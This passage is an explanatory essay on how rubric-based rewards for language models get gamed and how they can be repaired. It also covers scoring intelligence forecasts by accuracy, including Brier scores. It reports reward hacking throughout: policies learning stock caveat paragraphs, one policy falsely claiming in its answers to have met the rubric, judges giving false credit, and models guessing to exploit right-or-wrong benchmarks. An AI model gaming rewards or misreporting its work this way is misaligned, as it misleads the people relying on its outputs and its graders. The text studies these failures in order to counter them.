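A harmless paraphrase moved each reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, name one more item and still score higher. But even the weighted sum did not reward every empty phrase, since merely naming the topic earned nothing.

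### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, rewrites the rubric once, before training. A language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups and describes each group in a paragraph that ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group. The training judge then gives one yes/no verdict per group:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

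Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 if not, and *W<sub>k</sub>* is the combined weight of group *k*. Failing one criterion makes the product zero, so the answer earns either all of the group's weight or none.

One training question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, worth 233 points, are merged into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it omits either the recommendation to seek urgent care or the advice not to eat or drink, so one that sends the user straight to hospital without that advice loses a quarter of the marks.

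The communication group fails if the answer doesn't end with a summary repeating the main safety message. This failure clause contains a presence criterion, which a stock closing line could satisfy.

### The strait reports again

The strait reports could earn 10 points: 4 for a supported key judgement and 2 each for sources, uncertainty and alternatives. Report A lacked only the alternatives, and Report B lacked only the supported key judgement. The table shows their scores from a strict judge under four rules.

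| Rule | Report A | Report B | A with stock paragraph | Gain from the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all four | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Other items count only if the judgement is supported | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Two groups: sources and judgement (6), uncertainty and alternatives (4) | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| One group of all four | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The second rule treats Report B, whose caveats qualify an unsupported judgement, as a policymaker would want. Other researchers have proposed similar rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps how criteria depend on one another and adjusts the credit for each accordingly.

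Grouping criteria can lower the score of a sound report such as Report A. With two groups, Report A loses its 2 points for uncertainty because it lacks alternatives. With a single group, it scores zero, the same as Report B, so training can't teach a model to prefer the sound report to the empty one.

The stock paragraph completes the set under every rule, and larger groups make it more valuable. If criteria pass or fail independently, the gain from moving criterion *i* from never met to always met is

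$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\ j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose a policy describes its sources and expresses uncertainty 90 per cent of the time each, but supports its judgement only 20 per cent of the time. With all four items in one group, always mentioning alternatives is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.6 points, compared with 2 points under addition. If the policy learns to support its judgement 80 per cent of the time, the same habit is worth 6.5 points. Grouping therefore rewards stock caveats less than addition does while the policy rarely supports its judgement, but more once it usually does.

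A failure clause could prevent this, but only if someone thinks of it and the judge applies it. Suppose the group for uncertainty and alternatives fails "if the alternatives would fit a report on any other country". Under the two-group rule, Report B would then drop to zero, and Report A with the stock paragraph would go back to 6.

No rule for combining verdicts helps if the verdicts are wrong. If a lenient judge passes all four items, Report B gets full marks under every rule in the table. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers increasingly included claims to have met the rubric even when the required derivation was missing, and the judge could still give such answers high scores. The equivalent in an intelligence report would be a sentence stating that the analysts had considered all plausible alternatives, when the report doesn't show that analysis.

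### What the controls show

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an unusually full set of comparisons for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. The results are averaged over three runs, except for those of the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
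| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria made almost no difference. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the method of combining verdicts matters in itself.

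It is weaker evidence for the all-or-nothing rule. In medicine, partial credit did about as well, and so did an overall rating from a judge that had read the whole checklist, the variant that Gunjal and colleagues had found best in 2025. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that the only feature these variants share is that none of them scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit in medicine without building any groups. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while none of the simpler variants recovered more than 3.2.

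One extra criterion, which required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, also helped. Adding it to the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did, and adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles the test.

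ProRubric repaired only part of the damage. Its appropriateness score stayed 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can still raise its reward by writing more. With a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. ProRubric also scored 1 to 2 points below the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a test of research questions that rewards broad coverage.

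Imitation worked better than any of these rewards on the medical measures. The researchers trained the same model to copy RubricHub's example answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates. It reached 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The harm here apparently came from optimising against a rubric rather than from using one to choose good answers. Imitation lowered some other scores, including a 12-point drop for the larger model on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

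Language models produced all the appropriateness and coverage scores. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also wrote ProRubric's groups, but using another model's groups changed the result by less than two points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 across all the consensus criteria, close to the average physician's 0.65. On the hedging criteria, the figures were 0.61 and 0.66. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored ProRubric above the weighted sum, by 20.3 to 14.4, but scored plain grouping highest, at 22.4. The evidence for grouping therefore looks stronger than the evidence for rewriting the groups with failure clauses.

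MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam, so it can be scored without a judge. The smaller model scored 65.2 per cent before training, 62.6 after training on the weighted sum and 65.1 after training with ProRubric. Grouping seems to have prevented a small loss of medical knowledge, but a multiple-choice exam can't show whether caveats improved.

### Hiding part of the rubric

ProRubric changes the rubric once, whereas Rubric Dropout, by Yang and colleagues, changes which criteria count at every step. It removes a random share of the criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, but always keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

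The idea comes from neural networks, where switching off random units during training stops the network from relying too much on any one of them. Yang and colleagues expect that if a criterion is often missing, a policy will rely less on a trick that satisfies only that criterion. They call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

The "overclaim" rate, one of their measures of hacking, is the share of criteria that the training judge passes but a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejects. The figures below are averages over steps 400 to 600 for their 8-billion-parameter model on questions from outside the training set.

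| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half hidden | Science, full rubric | Science, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Overclaim rate | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced hacking in both subjects, but most of it remained. In medicine, the best score during training hardly changed (31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half the criteria hidden), so the main benefit there was a slower decline after the peak. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain about as much. Hiding 60 per cent of the criteria made the late scores slightly worse than hiding none.

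Related criteria can weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Chance could account for some of these gains, because the team ran nearly every setting only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria hidden, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a second, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric.

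Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) provide an outside check in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a different judge and found that dropout helped on all four of their benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the late-training average was 40.7 per cent with the full rubric, 43.9 with 30 per cent hidden and 45.0 with half hidden. This is the best evidence for dropout that doesn't rely on grading by a language model, although the test has only 198 questions.

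Their own method did better still, at 49.7 per cent. It sorts criteria by topic, such as factual reliability or communication style, and gives each topic equal influence when comparing answers, so that a topic with many criteria doesn't outweigh one with few. For intelligence reports, this could backfire if caveats were a separate topic, because a few easy criteria about caveats would then count as much as all the criteria about evidence.

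### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout, describes a method called RubricArmor for finding what a rubric has left out, which neither grouping nor dropout does. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

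Their method alternates between attack and repair:

1. One model writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious flaw, and describes the flaw.
2. A second model marks the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the flaw is real and does substantial harm.
3. Another model revises the rubric. The change stands only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the revision is justified.

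The process runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted change. An answer counts as a hack only if it receives full marks and has a confirmed, substantial defect.

The main results instead measure how often a rubric gives the higher score to the better of two answers. Across nine sets of pairs, accuracy rose from 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go to 77.1 per cent after attack and repair. The strongest rival method, from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached 74.0 per cent by refining rubrics to separate excellent answers from merely great ones. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing answers, and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers without a deliberate flaw. Concrete bad answers therefore seem to show what a rubric lacks better than general criticism does.

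For some of these pairs, the better answer is the objectively correct one, so this evidence doesn't depend entirely on a model's judgment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models with the repaired rubrics and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though these results do depend entirely on the judgment of GPT-4.1. Their models also led whenever the benchmarks corrected for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less hacking, which is fair because, unlike the Rubric Dropout team, they didn't track false credit during training.

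### Would a stock caveat still earn its point?

None of the three teams tested this directly, so the middle column of the table is an inference from how each method works. The last column gives the closest evidence.

| Repair | Does a stock caveat still earn credit? | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Not if the rest of its group fails. Otherwise it can earn the whole group's weight, unless a failure clause excludes it | The reward for naming an item fell from +7.3 to +2.2 |
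| Rubric Dropout | Yes, whenever its criterion is visible | The larger model met more criteria about limitations, the 4-billion-parameter model did not |
| RubricArmor | Only if no repair has made its criterion specific | None on caveats |

Rubric Dropout changes the incentive least. It must keep three criteria visible, so it can hide only one of the strait rubric's four items at a time. In the earlier example, four of the 16 versions of Report A contain the stock paragraph. The item on alternatives is visible in three steps out of four, and in those steps the versions with the paragraph still get the same +1.7 after rescaling. In the fourth step, that item is hidden and all 16 versions tie. The policy therefore still learns the stock paragraph, but about three-quarters as fast.

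The results on limitations are somewhat more encouraging. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model met 52.4 per cent of criteria about limitations after training on the full rubric and 64.8 per cent after training with half of it hidden, according to the stronger judge. These criteria are specific to particular research questions, so a general disclaimer should satisfy few of them. The 4-billion-parameter model's results were nearly the same in both cases (51.0 and 50.5 per cent).

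RubricArmor should be good at catching Report B. An attacker could submit a similar report, a quality judge could confirm that it doesn't help a shipping minister, and the repaired criterion could require evidence that closure is more or less likely. Report A with the stock paragraph is harder to catch. The forecast is sound and the paragraph only wastes the reader's time, so the quality judge would probably not find a substantial failure. "Considers alternatives" would then stay unchanged, and because RubricArmor still adds up equally weighted criteria, the paragraph would earn a point.

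Scoring each sentence comes closer to solving the problem. Ryu and colleagues give every criterion one unit of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that help to meet it. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary, and the final reward combines coverage with the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. In medicine, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the resulting model beat the untrained one in 68.0 per cent of comparisons, while a model trained with the standard reward did so in 3.1 per cent. If three stock sentences on uncertainty helped to meet the same criterion, each would get a third of a unit, and all three might count as unnecessary. But a single stock sentence would keep the whole unit, because the rubric defines what is necessary.

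An agency could check its own rubric without training anything by adapting the editing test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It would add the same stock paragraph of caveats to a few hundred finished reports, have the judge score each report with and without it, and compare the totals. It could then repeat the test with a paragraph written for each report by someone who knows the country. If both kinds of paragraph raise the score by the same amount, the rubric rewards the form of a caveat rather than its content, however the criteria are combined.

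## Scoring judgements by their accuracy

All the grading methods so far score a report on its contents. An agency could instead compare the report's predictions with what later happens. A stock caveat doesn't raise this score because it doesn't change the prediction.

Riehle describes accuracy as one of three tests that agencies apply to finished reports, along with whether a report meets the tradecraft standards and whether it made a difference to a decision. A report can be accurate and meet the standards without affecting a decision. In October 1990, a US National Intelligence Estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up within a year and that violence would follow. The estimate was well argued, but it had little effect on policy. Officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, and the estimate said there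 was little the United States could do.

### What a hedge costs under the Brier score

The most common score for probability forecasts comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950:

$$B = (q - o)^2$$

Here *q* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. An analyst who believes the probability is *p* but states *q* can expect a penalty of

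$$E[B] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how uncertain the event is, and the analyst's wording does not affect it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one the analyst believes. The table applies this to an analyst who, like Report A's author, believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the strait will stay open.

| Stated probability | Penalty if it stays open | Penalty if it closes | Expected penalty |
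|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Retreating to 50 per cent therefore raises the expected penalty by 0.09, and false certainty raises it by 0.04. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Another proper rule takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Its penalty for confident mistakes has no upper limit, while a Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

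Report A gets the same Brier score with or without its stock paragraph. Report B can't be scored, because "may move to close the strait" is compatible with almost any probability. If graders leave such statements out, a vague writer never gets a bad score. This could affect many reports. Riehle cites a 2016 review of naval intelligence reports that classed 45 per cent of judgements as unclear. ODNI's evaluators have sometimes tested accuracy separately on request.

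A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. The honest analyst gives the strait a one in five chance of closing, and if it does close, the colleague who said 50 per cent gets the better score. The honest analyst's expected advantage of 0.09 would reach twice its standard error only after about 30 independent questions like this one.

### The case for keeping score

Many officials have regarded scoring intelligence as impossible or unwise. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) answer their objections one by one in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

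One objection is that a probability can never be simply wrong. Someone who says that the top card of a shuffled deck probably isn't an ace has made a good estimate even if an ace turns up. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree, but reply that agencies should judge many estimates together, since a poker player who misjudges the odds wins some hands but loses over time.

Scoring is meant to measure the analysts' judgement, not the true odds of one event. This answers another objection, that every intelligence question is unique and so nobody can check a 60 per cent estimate by repeating the situation. If the same questions kept coming back, agencies could take the odds from past results and would hardly need judgement.

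Judgements written in words can still be scored, because US agencies already put their probability terms in a fixed order. A grader can assign each term the midpoint of its probability range, or avoid numbers and check whether events that analysts called "very likely" happened more often than those they called "likely". Analysts could also record numbers for internal use without changing the published text.

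In 1969, the CIA's Abbot Smith estimated that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that several people could share the work. Split among a team of four over the same period, it comes to little more than one judgement each per working day.

They also argue that scoring would protect analysts. Without a record, an analyst who gets one big question wrong cannot show that they are usually right. Agencies have the same problem with Congress, which held hearings after the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised them. Scores would also show whether lengthy reviews and special analytic techniques improve forecasts.

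The same goes for the tradecraft standards. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who say the agencies have placed "a massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow process standards will be more accurate.

The argument that judgements can be scored is convincing when the judgements are clearly stated. Friedman and Zeckhauser admit that they don't know what share of US estimates is clear enough to score, and the 2016 review suggests that a large share may not be.

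### Scores for real forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored the accuracy of 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. Each forecast had a numerical probability, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely", and subject experts determined what had happened.

The average Brier score was 0.074. Always stating the overall rate at which the events occurred would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 per cent.

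The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than the stated numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Poor calibration, most of it underconfidence, accounted for 0.016 of the average penalty of 0.074. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts towards the extremes, for example changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 to 10, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the adjustment using the same forecasts, so it might help less with new ones.

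Unlike a stock hedge, this caution was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, and the numbers still separated likely events from unlikely ones very well. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, adds that forecasters who are right most of the time can hardly be overconfident.

Vague wording was a problem in Canada too. About 16 per cent of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" with no number. Counting these as 50 per cent raised the average penalty to 0.097, which is still good. Another check, which covered forecasts with ambiguous outcomes (about a fifth of those with numbers), gave an average penalty of 0.090.

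A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used terms they could convert to numbers. It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that the scores were good mainly because the topics were easy. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies don't track their accuracy, so few others could make such a comparison.

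Some officials should hedge more. Jeffrey Friedman later surveyed nearly 1,900 national security officials from more than 40 NATO and partner countries. According to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*, when these officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only about 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, saying 90 per cent brings an average penalty of 0.33, so they would have done better by saying 50. Part of the difference from Canada may be that these were survey answers rather than finished reports. But a rule that discouraged caveats would help the Canadian analysts and harm these officials, whereas a Brier score would push each group to express only as much confidence as its knowledge justifies.

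### Do rigorous reports forecast better?

In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) directly tested the agencies' assumption that reports with higher marks on ODNI's rating scale are more accurate. They used reports by trainee analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces.

The trainees took a four-week course in which they answered real security questions from open sources, first in small groups and then alone. Each report was in Dutch and about 3,000 words long. The archive yielded 248 reports from February 2018 to March 2024, but the researchers could use only 105. Of the rest, 92 described a situation without predicting anything, 30 had deadlines that had not yet passed, 13 had no written report, six gave no probability and two made only conditional predictions.

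Two raters measured rigour by marking the reports on seven of the nine tradecraft standards, leaving out consistency and visuals, for a maximum of 21 points. Under the accuracy standard, they marked how well a report described the key factors behind the predicted event, because the outcome was measured separately. After training, their agreement on ten test reports was 0.84 (1 is perfect), and they then divided the remaining reports between them.

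To measure accuracy, the researchers converted each probability term to the middle of its official Dutch range, so that "likely" (60 to 90 per cent) became 75 per cent. They searched a news database to see whether each forecast event had happened, and calculated a Brier score. They also counted each forecast as a success if it was on the right side of 50 per cent and a failure if it was not, leaving out the 25 forecasts of exactly 50 per cent.

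The average rigour mark was 8.2 out of 21, and the average Brier score was 0.185. The correlation between the two was −0.36. Lower Brier scores are better, so more rigorous reports tended to be more accurate, but the link was modest. Rigour distinguished successful forecasts from failed ones more clearly. In a random pair of one successful and one failed forecast, the successful one would come from the more rigorous report about 75 per cent of the time. Even so, roughly a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor rigour.

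Four standards had no significant link with the Brier score: sourcing, distinguishing information from assumptions, alternatives and relevance. The overall link must therefore come mainly from the standards on uncertainty, logic and accuracy. Two of the four, sourcing and alternatives, are among the easiest standards to meet with stock phrases.

Source notes and alternatives can still be useful. A passage on what an attack on the oil terminal would change can help a policymaker prepare, even if it doesn't make the 80 per cent estimate more accurate. Many of the trainees' reports also misrepresented sources or cited material that the raters couldn't trace, and many presented alternatives poorly.

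In this study, the forecasts of 50 per cent came closest to being empty hedges. The predicted events happened 28 per cent of the time, so "even chance" often seems to have meant "we don't know", a habit that Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn about. Each of these forecasts got a penalty of 0.25, whereas forecasts of 28 per cent would have averaged about 0.20. The reports behind the 50 per cent forecasts were less rigorous than those behind successful forecasts, and about as rigorous as those behind failures.

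The study can't show that following the standards improves forecasts, because able trainees may both write better reports and predict better. The raters also marked old reports about real events, so they may sometimes have known the outcome, which can make a correct forecast seem better reasoned. Manger and van der Weide add that the US scale may not suit Dutch reports. Their trainees had little experience and no secret sources, and their instructors held them accountable for their process, not for their results.

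### Right-or-wrong grading and guessing

AI developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using questions with known answers. Most tests of this kind give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model never loses points by guessing. They asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

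In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may still rate such an answer below a fair one that contains false claims. Judges' dislike of expressed doubt also discourages models from admitting uncertainty.

Guessing and stock hedging are opposite faults, but they have a similar cause, which is that the score doesn't depend on whether the model's confidence is justified. A right-or-wrong test gives no credit for justified doubt, and a criterion such as "expresses uncertainty" gives credit for any doubt, justified or not.

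Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t$$

With a threshold of 90 per cent, a model loses 9 points for a mistake. If it is 80 per cent sure, it would expect to lose a point by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it loses 1 point for a mistake, and the same model would expect to gain 0.6 points by answering. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding this rule to existing benchmarks, because an extra test of honesty would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

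A confidence threshold suits questions of fact better than forecasts. A shipping minister can use a forecast that a strait has a 60 per cent chance of closing, but a model that must have at least 75 per cent confidence to answer would withhold it.

### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a probability with every answer and include it in the training reward:

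$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A right answer with 80 per cent confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This increases with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its confidence honestly. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

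The logarithmic score doesn't work in this formula, even though it is also proper. A model with a 50 per cent chance of being right would score about 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, but it could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that doubt was often justified. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

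| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, right-or-wrong training worsened calibration, while the Brier term improved it. In a separate mathematics experiment, calibration error was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the Brier term, and accuracy was almost the same.

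The calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. A model that attached "62 per cent confident" to every answer would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, but that number would be as formulaic as any stock caveat. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the trained model's confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly.

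Telling a model to write about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than training it with the Brier term. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

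The trained model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it answered the same question several times, it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, aiming to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

Developers could train a forecasting model in this way on past intelligence questions, but they would need questions whose outcomes the model hadn't already read about. The Brier term scores only the probability, so it would not discourage stock paragraphs in the rest of the report.

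### Where accuracy scores fall short

Some outcomes arrive too late or remain in dispute. The strait question has an answer within 90 days. But in 1950 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged a war with the Soviet Union unlikely, and by Riehle's account its wording could have applied to the rest of the Cold War. From 1955, US officials reviewed dozens of old estimates and sorted the judgements into "on target", "off the mark" and "cannot tell". They never produced an overall success rate, partly because they couldn't always find out what foreign governments had decided.

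Reading probabilities into vague text after the event doesn't solve this. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) re-examined a study in which five analysts gave their own forecasts and then estimated what intelligence reports implied about the same questions. The analysts' estimates were closely related to their own forecasts, so the reports' scores may partly have measured the analysts' own judgement.

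A good warning can also look wrong because it helped prevent the event it predicted. Suppose an analyst gives a 70 per cent chance that the strait will close, a naval force arrives in response, and the country backs down. The analyst gets a penalty of 0.49 for what may have been the most useful report of the year. Soon after taking command of Estonia's forces in 2018, Martin Herem reportedly told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description". If intelligence warns of a war and mobilisation prevents it, people will blame intelligence for a false alarm. They will also blame it if war comes without warning.

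The analyst could forecast instead that the strait will close "unless we send ships". But once the ships sail, nobody can check the forecast. Excluding such cases from the average would be fairer than counting them as errors, though someone would have to decide whether the response changed the outcome.

Proper scoring rules encourage honest answers, but analysts can still get better scores by choosing easier questions. A forecaster who gives the correct probabilities for coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.25, while one who does so for whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace gets about 0.07. An analyst with an average of 0.16 could halve it by adding an equal number of near-certain forecasts, such as that Switzerland won't invade Austria this month. Managers can prevent this by setting the questions themselves and comparing only analysts who answered the same ones. Having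 experts rate the difficulty of each forecast, as Mandel and Barnes did, also helps.

An average accuracy score covers only the questions someone thought to ask. The British committee's 1951 review of its own forecasts found few errors, but the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950. A database of forecasts, as Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest, would at least show whether an agency had considered an event before it happened.

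Many judgements aren't forecasts. Some concern the present or the past, as when US agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. Graders can score these if the facts later come out, but they may never learn what a leader intended. Other reports explain how a government works or why two factions distrust each other. Manger and van der Weide had to set aside more than a third of their archive because those reports made no prediction, though a policymaker may still have needed the information in them.
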